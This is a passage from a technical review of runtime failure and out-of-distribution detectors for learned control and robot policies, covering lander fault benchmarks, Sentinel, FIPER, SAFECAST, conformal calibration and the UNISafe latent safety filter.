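The first four faults make the readings, or their pattern over a few steps, look wrong, and the best detectors separate them from clean data almost perfectly. Scaled dynamics are harder to detect when the change is small. In a separate test of severity, the dynamics model had an AUROC of 0.927 when every change of state was 2.2 times its normal size, but only 0.608 at 1.15 times.

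A detector can respond to a stuck actuator without measuring the fault. The detectors receive the action the policy ordered, not the action the craft carried out, which the simulator stores in a separate field. Density estimation does best on this fault because the craft soon reaches positions and speeds that are rare in clean flights. If an engineer could read the state of the engine, comparing it with the order would detect the fault more directly, and before the craft strayed.

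Each delayed state looks ordinary on its own. The delay is detectable only because the states no longer match the current actions, which is why the dynamics model ranks first. This mismatch is small when the lander is moving slowly, because its state ten steps earlier was almost the same.

When the fault affects only one action, the states also look ordinary, and many of the transitions really are. Yet the benchmark labels every step after 166 as faulty, including those on which the main engine is off. Suppose the main engine fires on 27% of steps, the detector perfectly identifies all of them, and the other 73% look just like clean flight. The AUROC would be

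$$0.27 \times 1 + 0.73 \times 0.5 = 0.635,$$

almost exactly the reported figure. The paper doesn't report how often the engine fired, so the dynamics model may be missing the fault or may be catching most of the steps on which it acts.

Mittag and colleagues conclude that a designer who picks one detector has to accept blind spots. However, using the dynamics model alone reduces ranking performance only slightly. It averages 0.874 over the nine faults, and choosing the best detector for each fault after seeing the results would raise the average only to 0.893.

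Ensemble disagreement averages 0.720, behind the dynamics model, the time-series statistics (0.839) and density estimation (0.730). This doesn't contradict the 2021 benchmark, which compared ensembles only with dropout and DropConnect and measured the spread of the policy's own outputs instead of predictions of the next state. The newer comparison suggests that checking a prediction against what happened is more informative than checking it against other predictions, which may all share the same gap in their training data. But it covers only one policy in one simulation, with eight inputs and no camera.

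### Good rankings and late alarms

A detector with a high AUROC can still raise its alarm late, because the timing also depends on the threshold. Mittag and colleagues set the dynamics model's threshold at its highest score on held-out clean flights. This keeps false alarms rare, but it also leaves most faulty steps below the threshold. Averaged over the nine faults, the best-ranked detector took 272 of the 334 available steps to raise its first alarm.

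The next table shows the five harder faults. The last column gives how many of 334 clean steps would raise false alarms if the threshold were instead set low enough to catch 95% of the faulty steps.

| Fault | Best-ranked detector | Average steps to first alarm | False-alarm steps in 334 at the lower threshold |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Stuck actuator | Density estimation | 45 | 170 |
| Scaled dynamics | Dynamics model | 297 | 57 |
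| Delayed observations | Dynamics model | 323 | 283 |
| Gradual drift | Dynamics model | 326 | 163 |
| Scaled dynamics for one action | Dynamics model | 334 | 293 |

For scaled dynamics, the lower threshold gives false alarms on 17% of steps. If each alarm triggered a fallback, the fallback would take over about 57 times in the last two-thirds of a normal flight, or less often but for longer if the false alarms came in clusters. The higher threshold avoids this but usually gives no useful warning. An engineer would look for a compromise between the two, but choosing the lower threshold requires examples of the fault, which aren't available when a detector is fitted only to clean runs.

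The average delay also doesn't distinguish missed alarms from late ones, because a run with no alarm counts as 334 steps. An average of 297 could mean that 16 of the 20 runs had no alarm and the other four had one after 150 steps, or that every run had an alarm near the end.

A short delay isn't necessarily a good sign either. For the fault that affects only one action, the cumulative sum was the fastest detector, with an average delay of 146 steps. Its AUROC was 0.470, slightly worse than guessing, so the fault probably had little to do with the alarms. An alarm that went off at random on 1% of steps would have an average delay of about 96 steps, shorter than every detector's average in the benchmark except that of the time-series statistics, which took 49 steps. A delay therefore means little without the false-alarm rate at the same threshold, and the published tables don't report the two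 together.

Adding up evidence over several steps can help. In the 2024 benchmark, Nasvytis and colleagues applied a cumulative sum to both their own detector and the dynamics model, with a threshold intended to give false alarms in 1% of clean episodes. In the cart task with severe action noise, the dynamics model needed fewer than two steps to raise an alarm. But on a simulated robot arm with a severe extra force, it typically raised no alarm before the episode ended at about 200 steps, despite an AUROC of 0.98. So the gap between ranking well and warning in time isn't limited to the lander or to one strict threshold.

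### What the labels record

The benchmark's labels mark when a fault began, not whether the policy was failing. The five faults in the recordings can't have caused a failure, because the policy never received the altered readings and flew the craft exactly as it would have in a clean run. An AUROC of 0.999 for sensor noise shows that the detector could recognise edits to the record of an ordinary flight, but not whether the policy would have crashed if it had received those readings.

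The other four faults affected the flight, but some faulty steps must have been harmless. Gradual drift, for example, begins by increasing each change of state by less than 1%, and the policy may well be able to correct for that. Mittag and colleagues don't report how many of the faulty flights ended in a crash, so we can't calculate a missed-failure rate.

The two kinds of label can lead to opposite conclusions. For example, of 20 flights with scaled dynamics, 12 might land safely and eight might crash. A detector that raises an alarm in all 12 safe landings and none of the crashes would detect the fault in 60% of the flights but miss all the failures. Fault labels would make it look moderately useful, although it could not have prevented any of the crashes.

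The simulator could supply the missing information if researchers fed the noisy or delayed readings to the policy during the flight and recorded whether the lander crashed. They would also need to find the last step from which a fallback controller could still have landed the craft, because an alarm after that step is too late. The missed-failure rate would be the share of crashes with no alarm by that step. Crashes in clean flights would count too, although the present labels treat every step of those flights as normal.

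### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong outputs

Guérin and colleagues had made the general form of this objection in 2022, using image classifiers. They define a model's *scope* as the set of inputs on which its output is correct:

$$\mathcal D_f = \{x : f(x) = \Omega(x)\},$$

where $f(x)$ is the model's answer and $\Omega(x)$ is the right one. A perfect error detector rejects exactly the inputs outside this set. A perfect OOD detector rejects exactly the inputs that don't come from the training distribution. The first depends on the model, so retraining the model changes which inputs the detector should reject. The second depends only on the data and would be the same for a good model and a useless one.

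They then tested how much protection a perfect OOD detector would give. They already knew which images were unfamiliar, so they used that knowledge as the detector's output. The test covered 27 sets of unfamiliar images and two classifier designs. Some sets contained objects from classes the model had never learned, and others contained blurred, brightened or deliberately manipulated versions of familiar images.

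New classes should be the easiest case, since the classifier is bound to get every image from them wrong. Even here, the perfect detector typically missed more than 7% of the classifier's errors, all on familiar images. It missed a larger share when the images were distorted or manipulated, and it also rejected many distorted images that the classifier got right.

The 7% depends on how many unfamiliar images the test contains, and the share could be much higher in ordinary use. If a classifier is wrong on 6.3% of familiar images and only 100 of 10,000 images show a new class, it makes 100 errors on the new images and about 624 on the other 9,900. A perfect OOD detector catches only the first 100, so it misses 86% of all errors.

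Guérin and colleagues also compared six real detectors and found that scoring them on unfamiliar images didn't reliably show which was best at catching errors. One detector, which draws a box around the features of the training images, caught the most errors overall but did not stand out on the usual OOD test. They improved a simple version of it by leaving out the training images that the classifier got wrong, since these outliers had stretched the boxes. It then caught 77% of errors, up from 75%, with almost no increase in needless rejections. For the lander, the equivalent would be to leave any crashed flights out of the 30 used for fitting.

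Others have adopted the distinction. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024), a study of how to choose alarm thresholds, defines a good monitor as one that rejects wrong predictions and accepts right ones, whatever the source of the input. Dario and colleagues, who work on camera-guided aircraft landing, call OOD detection at best a rough proxy for detecting errors. They add that engineers can often use the same detectors for either purpose and mainly need to change how they test them.

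The distinction is harder to apply to a policy than to a classifier. An image has one correct label, but several actions may be safe in the same state, and a poor action may do harm only much later. This is one reason a benchmark designer might prefer to label the start of a fault, which is known exactly.

### Detectors that measure something else

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that the common methods don't measure unfamiliarity properly. Some measure whether an input's features are far from those of the training data, and others measure whether the model is unsure which label to choose, but neither is the same as whether the input came from a different source than the training data.

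For example, a network trained to recognise aeroplanes, cats and trucks gave dogs almost the same features as cats, because nothing in its training required it to tell them apart. Mahalanobis distance on those features had an AUROC of 0.537 for detecting the dogs. A better distance formula can't fix this, because the network has discarded the information that the detector needs. Uncertainty was also unreliable. Across 14 image classifiers, an uncertainty threshold that accepted 95% of the familiar images also accepted more than 60% of the unfamiliar ones.

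Another problem with ensembles is that more training data of the same kind reduces the uncertainty about the models' parameters, so the models disagree less, even on inputs that remain just as unfamiliar. Li and colleagues tested this with a related method that estimates uncertainty in a network's last layer, and found that it got worse at detecting unfamiliar images as the training set grew.

They also object to density estimation, because normal data can't show which way a fault will move a reading. Suppose a reading averages 0 in normal use and 2 after a fault, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. A perfect model of the normal readings treats −2 and 2 as equally suspicious, although the fault hardly ever produces −2, so its AUROC is about 0.86. A rule that treats higher readings as more suspicious would score 0.92, but finding it requires knowing that the fault raises the reading.

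One remedy is to train the model on examples of unfamiliar inputs as an extra class. In one test, this worked only if the later inputs resembled the examples. A network trained to reject cups and skyscrapers also rejected bottles and cans, but it was poor at rejecting hamsters and mice, which resembled one of its normal classes, porcupines. A lander's detector trained on sensor faults might miss an engine fault.

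*Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) responds to this argument without trying to refute it. It reports a separate flaw in one widely used benchmark, which had included a class from the model's training data among the supposedly unfamiliar images. Correcting this raised the AUROC from 0.326 to 0.911. Some poor scores therefore come from faulty tests and are easy to fix, but this correction wouldn't help the network that confused dogs with cats.

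The evidence from Li and colleagues comes from classifiers, and it applies to some of the lander's detectors more than others. Density estimation and Mahalanobis distance are open to much the same objection, though they use the craft's actual readings, which have not lost information through training as a network's features can. Unlike an image classifier, the dynamics model can, one step later, check its prediction against what happened. If the craft falls twice as fast as predicted, the error is evidence that something has changed.

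The two critiques also lead to different recommendations. Li and colleagues want methods that estimate how likely it is that an input comes from a different distribution. The experiment with perfect OOD detectors implies that even if such methods worked perfectly, they would miss many errors. If a lander's policy tended to descend too fast on one kind of ordinary approach, the dynamics model could predict every step of the crash correctly and raise no alarm.

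## Robot policies that fail steadily, and the alarms built for them

A detector of unfamiliar conditions has nothing to detect when a lander crashes on an ordinary approach, but the crash itself is easy to see. Some monitors for robot arms therefore check whether the robot is getting its task done.

Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies*, built a failure detector called Sentinel. They divide failures into two kinds. In an *erratic* failure, the robot keeps changing its plan, for example by switching between passing an obstacle on the left and on the right. In a *task-progression* failure, the robot acts consistently but gets no closer to the goal, for example because it stalls, drifts away or puts an object in the wrong place. Sentinel runs a separate check for each kind and stops the robot if either check raises an alarm.

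Agia's (2026) doctoral thesis, *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, presents the same system and results. It adds that even a barely noticeable change in the scene can move a policy into a region where its training data were too sparse for reliable behaviour.

### Consistency and progress

Sentinel monitors diffusion policies, which turn random numbers into actions in small steps, like the flow-matching policies described earlier. Each time the policy runs, it plans the next 16 actions. The robot carries out the first four or eight, and the policy then plans another 16. Successive plans therefore overlap. If the robot carries out eight actions, the last eight of the old plan cover the same moments as the first eight of the new one.

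Two plans may differ even when nothing is wrong, because one random sample might go left around an obstacle and another might go right. The consistency check therefore draws 32 or 256 plans each time, depending on the task, and compares the whole sets. If half of the old plans go left and half of the new ones do too, the distance $D$ between the sets is close to zero. If nearly all the plans switch from left to right, it is large. The check adds up these distances over the run,

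$$\eta_t = \sum_{i} D(\text{old plans}_i, \text{new plans}_i),$$

and raises an alarm when the sum exceeds a threshold.

The check's detection rate depends on how often the policy replans. In a simulated task of pushing a T-shaped block into place, the check caught 95% of failures when the robot carried out eight actions between plans but only 61% when it carried out two. Agia and colleagues explain that so little changes over two actions that successive plans look alike even in a failing run.

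The progress check uses a *vision-language model*, which takes images and text as input and answers in text. The model receives a video of the run so far, a description of the task, the elapsed time and the time limit. It is prompted to write its own questions about the video, answer them, and conclude with "ok" or "failure". When given a single image instead of a video, GPT-4o flagged every successful run of a box-closing task, apparently because it couldn't detect whether the robots had closed the lids.

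### What each check missed alone

Agia and colleagues tested both checks on three more tasks. In simulation, two robots had to close a box with three lids or cover an object with a cloth. In the real world, a robot had to push a chair under a table. To create a shift, the researchers changed the box's size and moved the object and the chair beyond their positions in the demonstrations. The policy's success rate on the cloth task fell from 98% to 3%.

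Each cell below shows the missed-failure rate, then the false-alarm rate, over familiar and shifted runs together.

| Task and main kind of failure | Consistency check | Progress check | Both |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Box, erratic | 1% / 6% | 23% / 9% | 0% / 13% |
| Box, steady | 35% / 3% | 12% / 11% | 4% / 14% |
| Cloth, steady | 88% / 7% | 15% / 7% | 12% / 11% |
| Chair (10 failures, 10 successes) | 20% / 10% | 10% / 0% | 0% / 10% |

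In the cloth task, the robots usually let go of the cloth before reaching the object, without changing their plans. The consistency check missed 88% of these failures, and an alarm based on the variance among the policy's own sampled actions missed all of them. The failures were steadiest on this task, and Sentinel caught 88% of them, below the paper's overall detection rate of more than 97%.

Sentinel's two checks missed the same failures about as often as they would if their misses were independent. In that case, both would miss 0.35 × 0.12, or about 4%, of the steady box failures and 0.88 × 0.15, or about 13%, of the cloth failures. The measured rates were 4% and 12%. By contrast, Knight and Leveson's programs failed together about ten times as often as independence would predict. A plausible reason is that one of Sentinel's checks compares the policy's plans with each other, while the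 other compares a video with a task description. The samples are small, however. The reported percentages fit a total of 34 cloth failures, in which case the consistency check caught only one that the progress check had missed.

The progress check also depended heavily on which model ran it. Agia and colleagues used GPT-4o for the box and a majority vote over three prompts to Claude 3.5 Sonnet for the cloth. When the models were swapped, GPT-4o wrongly flagged 95% of successful cloth runs, and Claude wrongly flagged about two-thirds of successful box runs. The researchers seem to have chosen the models by their results on the same runs, so the rates in the table may be somewhat optimistic. These were leading models in 2024, and newer ones may well be more accurate.

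### Why a progress check can see a steady failure

Suppose a robot is about to drop a cloth too early. Its current plan is to open the gripper in half a second, and its next plan is the same. Nothing in the camera images changes the plan, so the consistency score, which rises when successive plans disagree, stays low until the cloth is on the floor. If no other check is in use, this is a confident failure.

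The progress check can catch this failure because the task description specifies where the cloth should end up. The policy's outputs don't contain that information, so neither does a comparison of the policy with itself or with copies of itself. The vision-language model was also trained on different data than the policy, so it is less likely to share the policy's error.

This advantage comes with a delay, because the mistake has to become visible first. In the cloth task, which had a time limit of 13 seconds, the progress check raised its alarms after 12 seconds on average. For the steady box failures, it took about 22 seconds out of 24. The researchers ran the checks on recordings, so these figures apparently leave out the model's response time, which averaged 14 seconds for GPT-4o. On a live robot, many of the alarms would have come after the run was over.

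Agia and colleagues accept the delay because they don't expect steady failures to need urgent intervention. That is reasonable for a misplaced cloth but not for an insulin overdose, where the first visible sign of failure may be the low glucose that the check was supposed to prevent.

### Conformal calibration

*Conformal calibration* sets an alarm's threshold from held-out cases so that the error rate is bounded if new cases resemble them. Sentinel's consistency check calibrates only on successful runs, so the bound applies to its false alarm rate.

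Suppose engineers record 99 successful runs that they did not use for training, give each a failure score, and set the alarm threshold at the 95th smallest score. The robot then makes one more successful run. If the new run is *exchangeable* with the other 99, meaning that every ordering of the 100 runs is equally likely, its score is equally likely to take any rank from 1st to 100th. It exceeds the threshold only if it takes one of the five ranks from 96th to 100th, so the probability of a false alarm is at most 5%.

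For $M$ calibration runs and a permitted false-alarm rate of $\delta$, the threshold is the $k$-th smallest score, where

$$k = \lceil (M+1)(1-\delta) \rceil$$

and the brackets mean rounding up. The argument doesn't require the scores to follow any particular distribution, and it holds even if the score is a poor indicator of failure.

A small sample can't support a strict bound. With ten runs and $\delta = 5\%$, the formula sets the threshold at the 11th smallest of ten scores, which doesn't exist. Setting it at the highest of the ten only limits false alarms to one in 11, or 9.1%. A 5% bound needs at least 19 runs. Agia and colleagues had 50 for each simulated task but only ten for the real chair task.

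A robot checks its score many times during a run, and each check is another chance of a false alarm. Sentinel's consistency check avoids this problem because its score is a running sum of distances, which are never negative. The sum can't fall, so if it crosses the threshold, it is still above it at the end of the run. Calibrating the threshold on the final sums therefore limits false alarms over the whole run.

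The 5% is also an average over all the calibration sets the engineers might have collected. With 99 runs, nine sets in ten would give a threshold with a true false-alarm rate between about 2% and 9%, and engineers with only one set can't tell whether their rate is above or below 5%.

The calibration runs have to come from the policy itself. When Agia and colleagues calibrated on the human demonstrations to save effort, false alarms rose sharply. The policy's small errors take it to states the demonstrators never visited, so even its successful runs look unusual by comparison. The researchers also removed successful runs with unacceptable behaviour, such as damaging the box, from the calibration set, so the bound covers only new runs that would pass the same inspection.

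### What a shift does to the guarantee

Exchangeability fails when the deployment runs come from different conditions from the calibration runs. In the box experiment, one of the competing alarms used features from an existing image network to measure how far the camera images were from those in the calibration runs. On the familiar boxes, it gave false alarms in 5% of successful runs, as intended. On boxes of other sizes, it gave false alarms in 100% of successful runs, because their scores had risen above the unchanged threshold.

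A shift can also lower the scores. Suppose the threshold is 10 and a failure would normally score 14. If the robot moves more slowly in the new conditions, its successive plans may differ only half as much, so the same failure would score 7 and raise no alarm. The false-alarm rate would not reveal this problem, because lower scores also mean fewer false alarms.

The consistency check did much better on the changed boxes, where its false-alarm rate rose only from 6% to 7%. That result covers one kind of shift, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that other shifts will raise the rate as little.

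Even without a shift, the bound does not limit missed failures, because it concerns only successful runs. An alarm that used a random number as its score would satisfy the 5% bound and miss 95% of failures. The results on the cloth task are hardly better, with a false-alarm rate of 7% and a missed-failure rate of 88%.

Engineers can bound missed failures in the same way if they have failed runs to calibrate on. An alarm that sounds at or above the 5th smallest score from 99 failed runs would miss a new exchangeable failure at most 5% of the time. But a threshold that low might flag most successful runs. The bound also requires the new failure to resemble the old ones, and a distribution shift puts that in doubt.

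### FIPER: two signals before an alarm

Sentinel recognises failures as they happen. Römer, Kobras and colleagues, in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025), try to predict them with a monitor called FIPER. It needs no examples of failure, and it raises an alarm only when both the observations look unfamiliar and the planned actions look uncertain.

To measure unfamiliarity, FIPER uses *random network distillation*, a technique that researchers first developed to help reinforcement-learning agents explore. A target network $g$ has random weights that never change. A second network $f$ learns to reproduce the output of $g$ on observations from successful runs. The score for an observation $o$ is

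$$s = \lVert f(h(o)) - g(h(o)) \rVert^2,$$

where $h$ is the part of the policy that turns camera images into features. On familiar observations $f$ has learned the right output, so the score is low. On unfamiliar ones, the two networks usually differ.

To measure uncertainty, FIPER samples many plans and calculates their *entropy*, which is low when the plans fall into a few tight groups. Suppose the gripper's next position falls into one of eight bins in a row. If all the plans choose the same bin, the entropy is 0 bits. If half choose the leftmost bin and half the rightmost, because the robot can pass an obstacle on either side, the entropy is 1 bit. If the plans are spread evenly over all eight bins, it is 3 bits. The variance is highest in the two-bin case, even though both routes are fine.

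Römer and colleagues tested FIPER on five tasks. Three were new tasks, in which a robot sorted blocks into boxes, stacked blocks, or folded a real rope into a pretzel shape. They created shifts by changing the block sizes, the target positions and how the rope lay at the start. For the other two, they reused the T-block and chair data from the Sentinel study. On average, FIPER's balanced accuracy was 78%, compared with 68% for Sentinel's consistency score. FIPER raised its alarms after 30% of the time limit, compared with 42% for Sentinel's score. A simpler detector beat FIPER at stacking.

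The detection rate depends on how FIPER combines its signals and sets its thresholds. The rates below are averages over all five tasks, with permitted false-alarm rates between 1% and 10%.

| Alarm when | Type of threshold | Failures missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| both signals are high | separate percentile for each step | 8% | 35% |
| both signals are high | conformal, varying over time | 28% | 16% |
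| both signals are high | conformal, constant | 41% | 13% |
| either signal is high | conformal, constant | 7% | 57% |

The paper highlights the 92% detection rate from the top row. The false-alarm guarantee does not cover that type of threshold, because such thresholds limit false alarms at each step but not over a whole run. With the thresholds the guarantee does cover, FIPER missed between 28% and 41% of failures. False alarms still exceeded the permitted 10%, probably because many of the successful test runs took place under shifted conditions. The researchers also used the same runs to train $f$ and to set the thresholds. This worked well in practice but, as they acknowledge, breaks a condition of the proof.

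Because FIPER requires both signals, it can miss steady failures. If a robot meets a strange object and plans the same wrong grasp in every sample, the observation score is high but the entropy is low, so FIPER raises no alarm. Römer and colleagues did not test FIPER on the cloth task, where most failures were of this kind. An alarm triggered by either signal would catch the strange object, but in their tests it also stopped more than half of all successful runs.

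They also found that running sums like Sentinel's are prone to the episode-length effect described earlier, because a sum keeps growing in a long run even if the plans don't become less consistent. In their tests, summing scores from the start of a run could raise accuracy, but it detected failures mostly because they lasted longer, and therefore detected them late. FIPER sums only the most recent scores.

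This may partly explain why Sentinel's consistency score had a balanced accuracy of over 90% on the T-block task in the original study but 71% in the later one. The later evaluation also averaged over several thresholds, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable.

### SAFECAST: reading the policy's hidden states

Another approach uses a *hidden-state probe*, a small network that takes the policy's internal activations as input and estimates the risk that the current run will fail. The SAFE detector works this way and sets its threshold by conformal calibration on successful runs.

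Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026), in *SAFECAST*, try to prepare such a probe for distribution shift. They alter the training conditions, rerun the unchanged policy and record whether it succeeds. Some alterations add distracting objects or clutter, and others reword the instruction, for example from "pick up the cube and place it in the bowl" to "grab the cube and drop it inside the bowl". They use these runs to train the probe and to calibrate its threshold.

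They tested the method on three policies that follow worded instructions: OpenVLA, π0 and π0-FAST. The tests on a real arm included new objects and tasks, clutter, different lighting and changed starting positions. The main measure was the *F1 score*,

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R},$$

where $P$ is the share of alarms that were correct and $R$ is the share of failures that the detector caught. The table gives averages over nine threshold settings.

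| Policy | Always predict failure | SAFE | SAFECAST |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| π0, simulation | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| OpenVLA, simulation | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| π0, real arm | 0.73 | 0.41 | 0.54 |
| π0-FAST, real arm | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.81 |

SAFECAST improved on SAFE in every row. But for π0 on the real arm, its F1 score was only 0.30 at the threshold meant to allow 10% false alarms. Unless its alarms were less accurate than random ones, this means it missed roughly four in five failures. A rule that calls every run a failure scores much higher because about 58% of the test runs failed, though it would be useless in practice, since the robot could never finish a task.

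Using the altered runs for training but not for calibration gave a better score of 0.45 at that threshold. One likely explanation is that successful runs in altered conditions also get higher risk scores. Including them in calibration raises the threshold, so the detector gives fewer false alarms but misses more failures.

The paper also reports areas under a curve, but these seem to cover only the range of thresholds tested. The rule that always predicts failure scores 0 instead of 0.5, so the figures can't be compared with the AUROCs of other detectors.

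In simulation, altering both scenes and instructions gave a higher F1 score than altering only one of them. But when Rajaprakash and colleagues added changes to lighting, texture and other features, the larger mixture generally did worse than distracting objects and simple rewording alone. A designer therefore can't prepare for unknown shifts just by adding more kinds of alteration.

Rajaprakash and colleagues state that their method doesn't restore the formal guarantee under arbitrary shift. Even a shift towards conditions that are in the calibration set can break it. Suppose half of the calibration runs are ordinary and half are altered, and the threshold gives false alarms in 5% of the mixture. If all of those alarms occur in altered runs, a robot that meets only altered conditions will have a false-alarm rate of 10%. That is the highest rate possible for either half, but there is no such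 limit for conditions outside the mixture.

Like the candy-picking monitor's recognizability score, a probe depends on what the policy has represented, and more training data for the probe can't recover a difference that the activations don't contain. A test with negated instructions suggests that such gaps can be large. When the researchers told π0 *not* to do a task, its success rate fell from over 90% to around 50%, so it apparently did the forbidden task about half the time. If the policy barely represents the word "not", its activations would give a probe little to detect. Adding negated instructions to the probe's training did not improve failure detection.

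### What carries over to reinforcement learning

Almost all of this evidence comes from policies trained to imitate demonstrations, and most of these policies generate several actions at a time. Römer and colleagues list reinforcement learning with generative policies as future work.

The consistency check is the hardest to apply to policies trained by reinforcement learning, because it needs overlapping plans and many of these policies, including the insulin and lander policies described earlier, output only the next action. Entropy is easier to calculate, since many of them assign a probability to each action. But training rewards a policy for settling on the action with the highest expected return, so its entropy may be low in unfamiliar conditions whether or not the action is right.

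Random network distillation needs only observations, and conformal calibration works with any score, so both transfer directly to reinforcement-learning agents, with the same limitations. Hidden-state probes should transfer too, since the SMARLA monitor already works in a similar way on these agents.

The progress check depends least on how the policy learned. In CoinRun, an agent that had learned to run to the end of the level would do so smoothly and consistently, and its estimate of future reward might stay high as it passed the coin. A vision-language model given the video and the instruction "get the coin" could detect that the coin is still there. But someone has to write the intended goal into the instruction. If the instruction were "finish the level", the model would probably output "ok".

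## A safety filter that counts high uncertainty as unsafe

Sentinel's progress check could raise an alarm only after a mistake had become visible. The insulin shield checked each dose in advance, but it had to forecast only one number, the patient's glucose. A robot that works from camera images needs a richer forecast, which it can get from a *latent world model*, a learned simulator that runs on compressed observations.

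### From a learned simulator to a filter

The encoder of a latent world model turns images and joint readings into a list of numbers $z$, called the latent state. A second network predicts the next latent state from the current one and an action. Feeding each prediction back into this network gives a forecast many steps long without new images. For safety, researchers add a classifier trained on labelled failures. It gives each latent state a margin $\ell(z)$, which is negative for a failure such as a toppled block.

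A *latent safety filter* uses this simulator to decide whether the robot could still recover after a proposed action. It relies on a value

$$V(z_t) = \min\left\{\ell(z_t),\; \max_{a} V(\hat z_{t+1})\right\},$$

where $\hat z_{t+1}$ is the predicted state after action $a$. $V$ is the lowest margin the robot would reach if it acted as safely as possible from now on, so a negative value means that failure is no longer avoidable. The researchers learn $V$, and a fallback policy that maximises it, by reinforcement learning inside the world model. In use, the filter predicts the state after the proposed action and hands control to the fallback if $V$ is too low there. The reasoning resembles that of a logical shield, with a trained network in place of the engineers' model. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*,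 described this design and compared it with a filter that knew the exact position of a simulated car.

A wrong world model can make the forecast, the value and the fallback wrong at the same time. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) gives an example with a simulated car. The world model's training data never showed the car entering a rectangular failure zone, so when the car is about to drive in, the model wrongly predicts that it will jump to a safe position outside. The value is therefore high, and the filter approves the drive. The fallback could choose the same route, because it learned from the same false predictions.

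### Measuring disagreement about the next state

Seo and colleagues' filter, UNISafe, adds an ensemble. After training the world model, they freeze it, encode the training data, and train several small networks to predict the next latent state from the current state and action. They use ten networks for the car and five for the robot arm. Each network $k$ outputs a bell-shaped distribution $f_k$ with its own mean and spread. The uncertainty score is the *Jensen–Rényi divergence*,

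$$u = H\left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} f_k\right) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} H(f_k), \qquad H(f) = -\ln\int f(z)^2\,dz.$$

Like the disagreement measure in Young's example, it subtracts the members' average uncertainty from the uncertainty of their combined prediction. For two members with the same standard deviation $\sigma$ and means a distance $\Delta$ apart, in one dimension, it simplifies to

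$$u = -\ln\frac{1+e^{-\Delta^2/4\sigma^2}}{2}.$$

If the means are 4 apart and $\sigma$ is 1, the score is 0.68, close to its maximum of 0.69. If $\sigma$ is 10, the score is only 0.02, because the two wide distributions almost coincide. The same gap therefore counts as disagreement when $\sigma$ is 1 but as ordinary noise when $\sigma$ is 10.

The score applies to a state and action together because a false prediction can look ordinary by itself, as with the car that jumped to safety. In a car test whose training data contained no failures, a filter based on a density estimate of the predicted states alone accepted 44% of unsafe states. Including the action reduced this to 12%, and the divergence reduced it to 5%.

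The divergence measures how much the ensemble members' predictions differ from one another, not from the world model's own prediction, so it is only indirect evidence that the world model is wrong. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that a separate ensemble may not reflect the model's true uncertainty. They also tried an ensemble of the world model's own dynamics networks, but its balanced accuracy in the same car test was 0.91, slightly lower than the separate ensemble's 0.94.

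### Turning uncertainty into something to avoid

The researchers set the uncertainty threshold $\varepsilon$ by conformal calibration on held-out runs. For each run, they find the score that 95% of its steps stay below. With 100 calibration runs on the block task, $\varepsilon$ is the 96th smallest of these scores. A new run from the same distribution then has at least a 95% chance of keeping 95% of its steps at or below the threshold. Like Sentinel's threshold, this one limits only false alarms.

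The filter's error rates depend heavily on the threshold. In the car test without failure data, the filter accepted 5% of unsafe states and rejected 7% of safe ones. Raising the threshold by 0.3 increased the share of unsafe states accepted to 56%. Lowering it by 0.3 reduced that share to 3%, but the filter then rejected 15% of safe states.

UNISafe then adds transitions above the threshold to the set of failures by changing the margin to

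$$\tilde\ell(z,u) = \min\left\{\ell(z),\; \kappa(\varepsilon-u)\right\},$$

where $\kappa$ is a positive constant. Suppose the predicted margins on a drive through the rectangular zone are 0.6, 0.4 and, after the false jump, 0.9. The lowest is 0.4, so the drive looks safe. If the uncertainty at the jump exceeds the threshold by 0.5 and $\kappa$ is 1, the last margin becomes −0.5 and the drive counts as a failure. The filter can therefore intervene several steps before the car reaches the zone, and the fallback learns to steer towards familiar states instead of merely reacting to an alarm.

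When even the fallback's action exceeds the threshold, Seo and colleagues propose stopping the robot and asking a person for help, although not every robot can stop safely.

Unfamiliar conditions can also be harmless. In the car task with a central obstacle, the area beyond the edge of the map was safe but missing from the training data. To stop the filter from avoiding it, the researchers used the car's true position to switch off the uncertainty penalty there. A robot that relies on its cameras wouldn't have this information.

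### What the uncertainty term gained and cost

In that task, the training data was 1,000 careful drives and 50 random ones. The filter without the uncertainty term accepted 30% of unsafe states, compared with 5% for UNISafe. From 181 difficult starting positions, the fallback kept the car safe 63% of the time without the term and 82% with it. Over all roughly 10,000 starting positions, however, it kept the car safe 98% of the time without the term and 97% with it. The advantage in classifying states also disappeared when the data included 500 or more random drives, so the term mainly compensated for missing data on failures.

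The block task was like Shithil and Liu's, with a simulated robot arm pulling out the middle block of three. The researchers applied the safety filter to one policy trained by reinforcement learning and another trained by imitation. A harder version varied the blocks' size, weight and friction. Each cell shows the share of runs that failed, then the share that ran out of time.

| Policy and version | No filter | Filter without uncertainty | UNISafe |
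|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Reinforcement learning, normal | 41% / 1% | 30% / 1% | 20% / 8% |
| Reinforcement learning, hard | 52% / 0% | 49% / 0% | 22% / 14% |
| Imitation, normal | 44% / 4% | 51% / 7% | 15% / 28% |
| Imitation, hard | 58% / 25% | 62% / 20% | 31% / 31% |

UNISafe had the fewest failures in every row, but it replaced 22–40% of the policy's actions, compared with 6–16% for the filter without the uncertainty term. For the imitation policy on the normal version, UNISafe's failure rate was 36 percentage points lower than that filter's, but its success rate was only 15 points higher because many more runs ran out of time.

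These figures don't show how many interventions were unnecessary. To measure that, one could restart the simulator at each intervention and apply the policy's original action, as in the test proposed for insulin doses.

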